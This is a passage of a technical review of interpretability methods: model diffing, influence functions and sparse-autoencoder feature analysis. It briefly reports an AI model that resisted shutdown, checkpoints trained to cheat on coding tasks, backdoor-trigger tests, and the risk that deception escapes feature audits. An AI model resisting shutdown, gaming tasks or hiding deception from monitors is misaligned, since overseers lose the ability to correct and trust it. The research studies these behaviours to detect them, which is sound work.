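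Some of the differences are harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues told both models not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying an unrelated sentence. Words beginning with "fail" appeared among the top J-lens words in 93% of trials with the finetuned model and 17% with the base model. "Damn" appeared in 82% and 30%. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model registered its failure to suppress the thought. But they didn't show that the failure caused these words to appear, and they acknowledge that the instruction itself might have.

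They also compared four checkpoints from a training process that deliberately produced a misaligned model. The first had ordinary training, and the second was also trained on documents about cheating on coding tasks. The third then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, and the fourth received safety training. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, they counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the J-lens. They found almost none in the first checkpoint but many in the second, before any reinforcement learning. The number rose in the third and fell only partly in the fourth.

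Comparing several checkpoints can therefore show when a change began, which helps a developer decide which stage of training to fix. But the researchers already knew what the model had learned when they chose the words. Someone looking for an unknown problem would have to notice the relevant words among many harmless ones. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic requested, predicts that the J-lens will be a limited tool, useful for tasks such as generating hypotheses during audits.

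### Simply comparing the answers

A much simpler option is to give both models the same prompts and ask a language model how their answers differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) tested this on answers to 1,000 real user prompts. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, an algorithm grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables".

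They compared this with a method based on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which passes both sets of answers through a third model and finds the SAE features that fire more often on one set. Neither method uses the internals of the models being compared, so the comparison tests whether an SAE helps to find differences in text, not whether crosscoders or activation differences are worth using.

The researchers then used 500 new prompts to measure how often each hypothesised difference appeared and how often it identified the right model. The two methods performed about equally well. The language model's hypotheses were more general, while the SAE's often concerned specific tokens. When the researchers compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods detected that the newer one used more tables, but the SAE method reported this as more frequent use of the pipe and hyphen characters that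 make up a table. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

Both methods also found that a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. This difference appeared in only 3.4% of the test prompts, but whenever it did, the finetuned model was the one giving the harmful advice. Only the language-model method detected that the finetuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The activation-difference study also included a Qwen 2.5 7B model trained on such advice, so at least some of the problems it detected can be found from answers alone.

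Both methods failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to assume its user was a woman. They correctly detected that its answers were shorter and sometimes repetitive, but this was only a side effect of the finetuning. The researchers found that the model had never stated the assumption in its answers to the prompts used. Few of those prompts gave it a reason to, and even then the behaviour was rare and inconsistent.

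Looking inside a model should help most in cases like this. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's activations could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but they didn't test this. A fair test would compare the best output-based method with activation differences and a crosscoder on the same models, including some finetuned on data mixed with ordinary text.

### What a comparison leaves out

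Model diffing can find only what changed between the two versions. If the original model already flattered users and finetuning didn't change this, the comparison won't reveal it. Comparing against a different starting model can help, but a base model also has abilities and tendencies that nobody has explained.

It can also be hard to tell whether finetuning taught the model something new. A chat-only latent might represent a concept learned during finetuning, or an old concept that now appears in new situations. Minder and colleagues say a crosscoder can't distinguish the two. This could matter a lot for a safety investigation, because a tendency that existed before finetuning might return if later training removes whatever was suppressing it.

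Most of these methods also assume that the two models use matching coordinates. Subtracting activations makes sense for a model and its finetuned copy, but not for two models trained separately, where the same neuron or direction may have unrelated meanings. Crosscoders can in principle compare such models because they learn separate directions for each one. However, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* notes that published applications have mostly compared base models with their finetuned versions. Even in those comparisons, the coordinates can match imperfectly, as the large changes in Gemma 3 1B's activations show.

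Researchers still have to interpret each difference and find out whether it matters. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes an earlier OpenAI method that began by selecting the SAE latents whose activations changed most after a problematic finetuning. This narrows the search, but the largest changes may have little to do with the problem. In Kempf and colleagues' Gemma model, shorter answers were much easier to detect than the gender assumption the researchers had trained into it.

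## Can influence functions trace an output back to training data?

Influence functions can often find training text that would make a language model more likely to produce a given output. They are much worse at predicting how the model would behave if it had been trained without that text. When the output is a fact, the passages they find often don't state it. Newer methods predict the effect of removing data far more accurately, but are hard to use on long training runs.

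Model diffing can show what a stage of training changed, but usually not which training examples caused the change. Leave-one-out retraining tests this directly by removing one example, retraining the model and checking whether the output changes. A training corpus can contain hundreds of millions of passages, so retraining the model for each one is infeasible. An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example from a single trained model, without retraining.

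### Deriving the formula

Influence functions come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang introduced them to deep learning in 2017. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise J(θ), the average loss over N examples. To measure the effect of one example z, we add its loss L again with a small weight ε, and minimise

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε to −1/N removes the example, and setting it to 1/N adds a second copy.

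At the lowest point of a smooth function, the slope is zero in every direction. The gradient, written ∇, is the list of these slopes, one per parameter. If the extra weight moves the lowest point from θ to θ + Δ, then

∇J(θ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ + Δ) = 0

Before the change, ∇J(θ) was zero. After a small step Δ it is about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each slope changes as each parameter changes. Substituting this, and ignoring the small change in ∇L, gives

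Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The gradient gives the direction in which the example pulls the parameters. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian divides that pull by the curvature of the average loss, so the parameters move furthest in directions where the loss is nearly flat. To get the effect on a particular output, we multiply the parameter change Δ by the gradient of that output's loss.

The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is a good test case because it is the value of θ that minimises the average of ½(θ − x)² over the four numbers. The mean is 4, so the gradient for 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The Hessian is 1. Dropping the 10 means setting ε to −¼, so the formula predicts a shift of ¼ × (−6) = −1.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true shift is −2.

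The prediction falls short because the formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, but dropping a number also removes its share of the curvature. Dropping one of four numbers leaves ¾ of the curvature, and −1.5 divided by ¾ gives the true shift of −2. With N numbers, the formula gives (N − 1)/N of the true shift, which is 75% for four numbers and 99.9% for a thousand. In more complicated models, the curvature also changes as the parameters change, but more data still helps because each example moves the parameters less.

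The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Neither assumption holds for large neural networks. They have many equally good solutions, so the loss is flat in some directions and the formula would divide by zero. Developers also usually stop training early, when the gradient isn't zero and some of the curvature may be negative. The standard remedy, called damping, adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. In a direction with curvature 0.001, setting λ to 0.01 reduces the factor that multiplies the gradient from 1,000 to about 91.

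### A poor match to retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence scores with the results of retraining. For a network small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 when they trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes the loss more bowl-shaped, and 0.51 when they trained it without. In another test, widening the network from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. For a large image classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs, the correlation was below 0.15.

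The last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing one photograph in 1.2 million may have no measurable effect. When Basu and colleagues trained the classifier for longer on all the photographs, its loss on one test image fell by 0.68, a drop that could easily hide the effect of removing one example. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined how researchers validate these scores, because the cause of the fragility was still unclear.

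*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the gap between influence scores and the results of retraining into five parts. Two are calculation errors, which were small. The other three were much larger: retraining from scratch can end at a different solution, damping keeps the parameters close to where they started, and retraining a model that had not finished training partly measures the effect of more training.

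Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate something else, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the finished model and finds the parameters that minimise

(change in predictions on the training data) + ε × (loss on z) + ½λ × (distance from the finished parameters)²

When ε is zero, the finished model already minimises this, even if its training stopped early. They tested the idea by deleting random training examples from classifiers of handwritten digits. The correlations between influence scores and the change in loss were:

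| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

They deleted only 20 examples per network, so the individual figures for retraining are noisy, but the difference between the columns is far too large to be chance. The difference shows that the calculation works. The PBRF can help researchers find mislabelled examples, but it can't show how a model would have developed if an example had been missing from the start.

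### Making the method run on a language model

A Hessian for a billion parameters would have a billion billion entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, avoided computing it with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It works in four steps:

1. Replace the Hessian with a version that treats the model's outputs as if they changed in a straight line when the parameters change. Its curvature is never negative, and damping keeps it above zero.
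2. Ignore interactions between different weight matrices, so that each matrix has its own smaller table.
3. Build that table from two much smaller ones. One describes how the inputs to the weight matrix vary together, and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. Combining the principal directions of the two gives a set of axes for the weights.
4. Run the model on training text and measure the average squared gradient along each axis, which serves as the curvature there.

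For a matrix with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full table would have 16 trillion entries, while EK-FAC stores about 21 million numbers. The influence of a training passage on an output is then

sum over all axes of (output's gradient × passage's gradient) / (curvature + λ)

where both gradients are those of the loss. A positive score means that adding the passage should make the output more likely.

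Influence functions still require a gradient for every passage, and computing these for a whole corpus would take as much computation as the original training. Grosse and colleagues sometimes considered only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the prompt and output. This takes little computation but misses passages related only in meaning. For most of their analysis, they instead scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages, and saved work by compressing the gradients of many outputs and scoring them all in one pass. These passages were still only a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed some of the most influential ones.

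They also considered only the MLP weights. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested this shortcut on a small transformer. Leaving out the attention weights lowered the accuracy score of the estimates from 0.612 to 0.523, so the shortcut keeps most of the signal.

### What influence looked like at 52 billion parameters

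Grosse and colleagues studied four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They checked EK-FAC against the PBRF on the smallest model, and it did about as well as a much slower standard method. They did not check it against retraining.

Influence was concentrated but rarely came from a single source. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the output. For famous quotations, the top passages always contained the quotation itself, so the method can detect plain memorisation. No clear case of such memorisation appeared in the assistant's ordinary replies.

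Larger models seemed to draw on more abstract similarities. In one example, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and wrote that it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the training passages ranked most influential shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but were about the Church of England and Israeli politics. For the largest, they included a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer asks its crew why they can't stay, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert.

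This fits the idea that the model was imitating stories about survival, but it is weak evidence about why the assistant gave that reply. The assistant was a larger, finetuned model, and Grosse and colleagues computed influence only on smaller models without finetuning. They also usually left out passages whose influence came from a few tokens, because they suspected those passages were spurious matches.

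The most surprising finding in "Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" was that influence depends on word order. A follow-up experiment took the invented fact "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" and measured how much various made-up training sentences influenced the model's prediction of the name. Sentences that put the name after the description had a strong influence, even when reworded. Sentences that put the name first had much less, and deleting the description from them made no difference, so the remaining influence seemed to come from the name alone. Translation showed the same pattern. A passage of English sentences followed by Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin translation, but only 0.030 with the order reversed.

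Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model processes input words in its lower layers and prepares its predictions in its upper layers, so training on a name in one role, as input or as prediction, doesn't update the information stored for the other. They also point out that influence functions describe only small changes to the finished model. A full training run might still teach a model to generalise across word orders.

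### Losing to a simpler method

Li, Zhao and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They finetuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on data in which they thought they knew which examples mattered, then checked whether influence functions ranked those examples first. Their baseline, RepSim, finds the training examples whose activations are most similar to those for the output.

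One test mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones and looked for the source of harmful answers. When half the data was harmful, each influence method ranked a harmful example first for Llama at least 92% of the time. When 8% was harmful, this fell to between 0.1% and 7.3%, no better than picking at random. RepSim was right 97.7% of the time. It also did better than the influence methods at matching grammar exercises of the same type and finding examples with the same backdoor trigger.

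Similar examples aren't necessarily influential, so these tests could favour RepSim. But Li and colleagues also found stronger evidence for RepSim. They finetuned new models on only the examples each method selected, and RepSim's selections produced better models on two of three datasets.

They give three reasons for the failure. First, damping can outweigh the Hessian. If two directions have curvatures of 0.001 and 0.01 and the damping is 0.1, the formula divides by 0.101 and 0.11, almost as if the curvatures were equal. Second, it is hard to tell when finetuning has converged. Third, they argue that parameter changes don't correspond to changes in behaviour, since harmful and harmless finetuning moved Llama's parameters equally far but only the harmful data made it unsafe. This last argument is weak because influence functions also use the direction of the change, which can differ when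 the distance is the same.

Li and colleagues didn't test EK-FAC, and RepSim doesn't succeed on every task. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that RepSim did badly throughout a test whose questions were worded differently from the training documents.

### Finding a fact and finding an influence

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the training passage that most influences a model when it states a fact, such as a country's capital, also states that fact. The study applied a method called TrackStar to an 8-billion-parameter model. TrackStar compresses each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers, which made it possible to search all 365 million passages in the training corpus. It also scales each gradient to a standard length, because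 long, irrelevant passages otherwise dominate the results.

They compared TrackStar with two text search methods that don't use the model: BM25, which looks for shared distinctive words, and Gecko, which compares meanings. The first score below is an average over 5,415 facts. A fact scores 1 if the top result states it, ½ if the second result is the first to state it, and so on. For the second score, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

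| Method | Finding text that states the fact | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11 points |

Text search was about twice as good at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had at least two and a half times the effect. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the answer's probability by 0.90 points, while sentences known to state the fact raised it by 0.52 points.

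Passages that don't state the fact can still help the model guess it. For a question about van Sheltema's native language, TrackStar's top passage mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. For a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu, and the model may have connected the name with Ethiopia and so with Addis Ababa. Other results were irrelevant, such as a gaming podcast for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

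A journalist checking a model's claim needs a passage that supports it, even if the model didn't learn from that passage. Text search is better for this than influence functions, and it takes much less compute. But a developer who wants to change the model's answer needs the passages that affect it, including any that don't mention the fact in question.

Chang and colleagues' results are less conclusive about which passages originally taught the model. Their test takes one more training step on a passage, so it measures the passage's effect on the finished model. If the model learned a fact early in training from a hundred clear statements, one more may now have little effect. The test also favours gradient methods, because the effect of a small training step depends on nearly the same product of gradients that TrackStar uses to rank passages.

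Yu and colleagues found that part of the difficulty in tracing facts can be fixed. They finetuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents contained each one. When they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share that EK-FAC recovered fell from 0.70 to 0.45. BM25 still performed well, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive names.

The standard loss was the cause, because its gradient for a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the token that states the fact keeps only a hundredth of its weight, and the rest of the document outweighs it. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. For one method that doesn't use a Hessian, these changes raised the share of documents recovered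 in one test from 0.01 to 1.00. Across several methods and datasets, the gain was 35 to 72 percentage points.

Chang and colleagues had tried a related loss and found it worse, but the version that failed badly applied its confidence correction once per passage, while Yu and colleagues apply theirs to each token. Yu and colleagues also tested their change of loss on an existing benchmark, where they retrained models to check the rankings. It improved scores for all three methods they tried, by a factor of up to 4.9.

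### Scores against actual retraining

Leave-one-out retraining is a poor standard for large models, even when researchers have enough compute to do it. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that the results of this retraining depend heavily on randomness in training and can miss the effects of groups. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, although removing all 50 would leave the retrained model unable to reproduce the fact. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that ranking examples one at a time ignores such interactions.

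Researchers therefore often remove many examples at once. They retrain a model on random subsets of the data, predict each result by adding up the influence scores of the examples in that subset, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results. *GRASP* (2026) uses this measure, called the linear datamodeling score, for pretraining data. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a typical version for GPT-2, which uses 100 subsets that each contain half the data.

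Removing a random half of the training data has effects large enough to measure, but it hardly ever removes every copy of a fact. If 50 documents state the fact, about 25 will remain. A method could therefore score well on this test and still be bad at predicting which documents would have to be removed for a model to forget something.

The method that Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in *MAGIC* (2025) predicts the results of retraining far better than other methods. It treats the whole training run as one long calculation whose inputs include a weight for each example, rather than approximating the Hessian at the end of training. It works backwards through every step to find how the final output would respond to a small change in each weight. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that these predictions match the results of removing data and retraining nearly perfectly.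 One backward pass per output is enough to predict the effect of removing any subset.

The method computes the influence function exactly, but it still extrapolates in a straight line from a small change, as in the example with the mean. It also fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so only the data varies. This removes the noise that made earlier comparisons difficult, and makes the prediction about one particular training run. That suits a developer investigating a specific model, but someone deciding whether to include a dataset in future models would care more about the average over many runs. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that this average isn't the only valid standard for explaining a particular model.

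Long training runs are the main obstacle. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) explains that the backward pass carries one quantity through every step without rescaling it, and over a full run it becomes too large for the computer to represent. If it grew by 10% per step, for example, it would have more than 400 digits after 10,000 steps. The method also needs a record of the training run, while EK-FAC needs only the finished model and some training text.

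Other work tries to make the older approach more accurate or reduce the compute and storage it needs. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) uses EK-FAC to speed up a slower calculation that can be more accurate. Storing one bit per number instead of 32 would shrink Chang and colleagues' compressed gradients from 87 terabytes to less than three.

Researchers still disagree about what influence estimates should be tested against. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) tests its estimates for groups of examples against the PBRF instead of retraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar, interprets a score as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a prediction of what would happen without it. This is a sensible way to read most influence scores published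 for language models.

### Causes in the data, not the mechanism

Influence functions are useful to someone who can change the training data. Chang and colleagues examined 1,592 wrong answers from their model and found support in the training corpus for 28.5% of them. Many of these supported answers weren't really wrong. For example, the benchmark listed Ricky Gervais as a comedian, and the model answered "actor". When an answer really is wrong, a developer may be able to find and remove the text behind it.

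Even a perfect influence score would not explain how the model produces its answer. Suppose we knew exactly which passages lead a model to name Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Removing them and retraining would change the answer, so we would have found a cause. But we still wouldn't know whether the model works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital, or has memorised a link between the two cities. Arora and colleagues tested this by intervening on neurons for "Texas" while the model was answering.

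Grosse and colleagues' method can roughly locate a passage's influence by splitting it among the layers. Influence on simple facts and quotations was mostly in the upper layers, and influence on arithmetic and programming mostly in the middle ones. This shows which weights a passage would change, but not what those weights compute. Their explanation for the word-order effect describes a possible mechanism, which researchers would have to test by looking inside the model.

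## Does the geometry of activations match the concepts a model uses?

The geometry of activations only partly matches the concepts a model uses. Language models represent many concepts along directions in activation space, and moving an activation along one of these directions often changes the output in the expected way. But activations also contain patterns that the model doesn't use, and quite different sets of directions can describe the same activations about equally well. Two newer approaches, the J-lens and the decomposition of a model's weights, avoid some of these problems by accounting for how the model uses its activations.

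PCA, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and many probes look for structure in the activations of a single layer. The hope that this structure matches the model's own concepts combines five claims:

1. Each feature is a single number.
2. Projecting the activations onto one direction gives that number.
3. The activation vector is a sum of features, each multiplied by its own direction.
4. The patterns visible in the activations are patterns that the model uses.
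5. People would recognise the features.

Researchers often treat these as one assumption, but each claim can hold while the next one fails.

### Days of the week on a circle

Suppose a model stores the day of the week as an angle, with Monday at 0 degrees and each later day about 51 degrees further round a circle. The angle is a single number, but no projection onto a single direction gives it. For example, projecting onto the Monday direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for both Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for both Thursday and Friday.

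Real models contain circles like this. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) reports them for days of the week and months of the year, and gives evidence that models use them to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. A 2025 study in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* found geometric structure behind a counting task.

Two directions can still describe a circle, one for the cosine of the angle and one for the sine. Together they are enough to read off the day of the week, but they split it into two features that mean little separately. They also hide the simplest description of the calculation, which is that adding two days rotates the circle by about 103 degrees.

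### Features that don't add up

Even if every feature has its own direction, the activations may not be the sum of the features. Suppose a model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace of its activations, with axes for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length. Each animal is a particular combination of attributes, so it also has its own direction.

In a two-dimensional example, size is the direction (1, 0), furriness is (0, 1) and elephant is (0.96, 0.28). When the text mentions an elephant, the activation is (0.96, 0.28). Projecting it onto the three directions gives 0.96 for size, 0.28 for furriness and 1 for elephant, and all three readings are correct. But multiplying each reading by its direction and adding the results gives (1.92, 0.56), twice the real activation, because the elephant direction already includes size and furriness.

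Different parts of the model could read the same activations in different ways. One circuit might look up facts about elephants, while another uses furriness to predict whether an animal will trouble someone with allergies. If researchers describe the activations only in terms of animals, the allergy circuit seems to depend on up to 1,000 animal directions. If they use only attributes, the elephant circuit seems to depend on up to 50 attribute directions. They could put all 1,050 directions in one dictionary and halve the strengths so that the sum still equals the activation, but then no strength would equal the value that a circuit actually reads, and every circuit would appear to use both animals and attributes.

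The example still works if the space has another 50 dimensions that give each animal an identity separate from its attributes. Circuits that read furriness would still get part of their signal from the animal directions. Without those dimensions, one could object that the model has no real concept of an elephant, only a bundle of attributes, because it couldn't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit if both were tiny, pink, furry and had no trunk. Even then, calling the attributes the only real features doesn't help anyone understand the elephant circuit, just as describing a model entirely in terms of its neurons can be accurate and still hard to follow.

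This is a thought experiment, so we can't infer from it how often real models work this way. But it shows that researchers could find a direction for every feature and still not have a dictionary in which every circuit looks simple.

### What one layer's activations leave open

Researchers who look only at activations can mistake a pattern in the data for a concept the model uses. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and computes x + y. In all its training data, y equals x². A plot of the activations would show a parabola, even though the network treats the two numbers separately and would add them just as well if y didn't equal x².

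Text contains far more such regularities than any model can learn to use. Comparing several layers doesn't necessarily help, because a layer that only rotates the activations preserves the parabola. A crosscoder trained on the activations before and after that layer would find the parabola in both.

An SAE can also divide up a real pattern differently from the model. For example, if activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions, an SAE might cover the curve with 500 features, each active on one short segment. The model might use only 100 directions, which describe most of the curve more coarsely but a few crucial stretches in finer detail. The activations alone don't show which stretches are crucial, because that depends on how later layers use them.

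A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also learn combinations of concepts that the model uses separately. Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape as separate features. An SAE could learn four features, one for each kind of object, with one active at a time, or two colour features and two shape features, with two active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the first option because fewer features are active. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the SAE could learn 10,000 features where the model has 200.

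SAEs sometimes learn separate features rather than combinations. If each input has five active features of one type and five of another, listing them separately takes ten active entries, while listing every pair takes 25, so the SAE would learn the separate features. But this sparser description could still be the wrong one, because the model may use the pairs in a later layer.

Some directions in the activations may be mere by-products of a calculation. For example, three ReLU neurons can approximate x² between 0 and 3:

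x² ≈ ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2)

Three neurons that compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), weighted by 1, 2 and 2, sum to exactly x² when x is 0, 1, 2 or 3. At 3, the neurons give 3, 2 and 1, and the sum is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. If the next layer uses only this sum, the only direction in the activations that matters is (1, 2, 2). The first principal component of the activations at those four points is about (0.78, 0.57, 0.26), which is 36 degrees away and gives the most weight to the first neuron, even though that neuron has the smallest weight in the sum. A large MLP layer may compute thousands of functions in this way, with each neuron helping to compute several of them. Directions that the next layer doesn't use could still look interpretable, because they are active whenever the model computes a particular function, but they have no effect of their own.

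Researchers can test whether a direction matters by changing the activations along it and watching the output. This rules out patterns that have no effect. But a direction close to the right one will also affect the output, so a successful intervention doesn't show that the researcher has found the exact feature the model uses. The need for this test also means that activations alone aren't enough to identify the model's features.

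A stronger reply is that people may not need the model's own features. Knowing that a model represents red squares is useful even if it represents "red" and "square" separately, and adding the effects of red squares and red circles gives the total effect of red. This seems right for monitoring, where a recognisable feature that fires reliably is often enough. It is less convincing as a defence of SAEs as explanations, because researchers turned to SAEs to divide up a layer's information better. The neurons already contain all of that information, with no reconstruction error.

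### Similar scores from an untrained model

If an SAE finds features that a model learned, it should do much worse on a model that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

They trained SAEs on the residual streams of the original models and of several randomised versions. Some versions used the weights from before training. Others replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance, and either kept or replaced the original token vectors. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector each time a token appeared, which removed any consistent connection between the input vectors and the text.

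A language model wrote descriptions of 100 features from each SAE. It then received passages with some tokens marked and used each description to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and randomised versions differed more in the smallest models, where features from the randomised versions scored lower. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer model.

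The result makes sense because language is already sparse before a model processes it. Suppose an input vector is

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each f is the strength of a feature and most are zero. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂) + …

A random layer changes the features' directions but not their strengths, so an SAE may be able to recover the same features afterward. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks with nonlinear layers can produce activations that look sparser than the inputs. They left open which effect matters more in a transformer.

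In the trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider variety of tokens, as they should if those layers represent more abstract concepts. Features in the random models usually responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. SAEs may therefore find learned features in trained models, as Heap and colleagues stress. But a high average description score can't show this, because a feature that fires on a single token is easy to describe whether or not the model has learned anything.

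### More than one dictionary

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) is evidence that activations don't have only one natural set of features, because SAEs trained on them should keep finding that set if it existed. The features an SAE finds also depend heavily on the text used to train it.

Because different training runs can produce SAEs with different features, a researcher who has trained only one SAE can't assume that its features are the ones the model uses. The model could still have definite features that SAEs are bad at finding.

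The size of the dictionary is another arbitrary choice. A dictionary that is too small has to combine several concepts in one entry, and one that is too large can have several entries for the same concept. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one entry for every activation vector in the dataset would reconstruct the data perfectly without explaining it.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the usual scores hide problems with the most active features because they count every feature equally. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten that fired most often typically made up 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs. The features with the largest shares tended to be harder to interpret, and more of them were near-duplicates of other features.

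Forcing an SAE to use fewer features at once may make it depend more on its dominant features. Zhang and Wang found this pattern for GPT-2 Small in 17 of the 18 combinations of SAE size and design they tested. Sparsity might therefore concentrate activity in a few vague features instead of splitting it into precise ones. But a feature with a large share of the activation doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the output, so the result is mainly a reason for caution about how researchers average their scores.

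### Would a complete list of features explain the model?

If all five claims held, a large enough catalogue of features would fully describe a model. Critics call this the strong feature hypothesis. It matters for safety because some researchers have suggested checking a model by listing all its features and looking for dangerous ones.

Researchers have found many concepts that models represent along a direction, and steering a model along some of these directions reliably changes its behaviour. But the hypothesis that models represent everything this way goes much further than this evidence.

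It's also hard to say what belongs on the list of concepts. "Dog" seems like a simple concept, but so does "greyhound", and "dog" could be a combination of all the breeds. Other features may not correspond to anything people would look for in a text. A program that repeats a step five times needs a variable to count the repetitions, but the variable makes sense only to someone who knows what the program is doing. If a language model had a similar counter, the passages that activate it most might look unrelated, even though the counter had a single, precise function.

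Naming a feature also may not explain how the model computes it. For example, saying that a model recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature doesn't explain how it recognises Arabic. The feature might respond to letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might depend on grammar and vocabulary, which would take much longer to explain.

The most serious problem for safety is that a system can behave in some way without having a feature for that behaviour. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. Its reason for preferring a move may lie in the result of the whole search, with no single number in the network representing it. Bacteria similarly behave as though they were trying to survive and reproduce, although they presumably have no internal representation of that goal. A language model might also behave deceptively through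 many separate habits, without a feature for deception. These examples only show that this is possible. Because a search for a deception feature would miss such deception, failing to find one would be weak evidence that the model is safe, although finding one would still be useful.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) provides some evidence on how many SAE features have a simple verbal role. Liu and Deng used the model's weights to calculate which tokens each feature promotes, then checked whether the top tokens were similar in spelling, whether they were similar in meaning, and whether the effect was concentrated on a few of them. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of the features passed all three tests. That share depends on the cutoffs, which they set at the medians of one layer.

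Liu and Deng also removed individual features. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer and model, removing a feature that had passed changed the score of its top token more than removing a similar-sized feature that had failed. The features that failed may still matter, for example by changing which positions a later attention head attends to. Liu and Deng point out that a description of the text that activates a feature can't reveal this kind of role.

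### Reading activations by their effects

The J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, interprets activations by what they make the model more likely to output. It is based on the Jacobian, a table of how much each entry of one vector changes when each entry of another changes slightly. If raising entry 3 of a middle-layer vector by 0.01 raises entry 7 of a final-layer vector by 0.02, the corresponding number in the table is 2.

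For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculated

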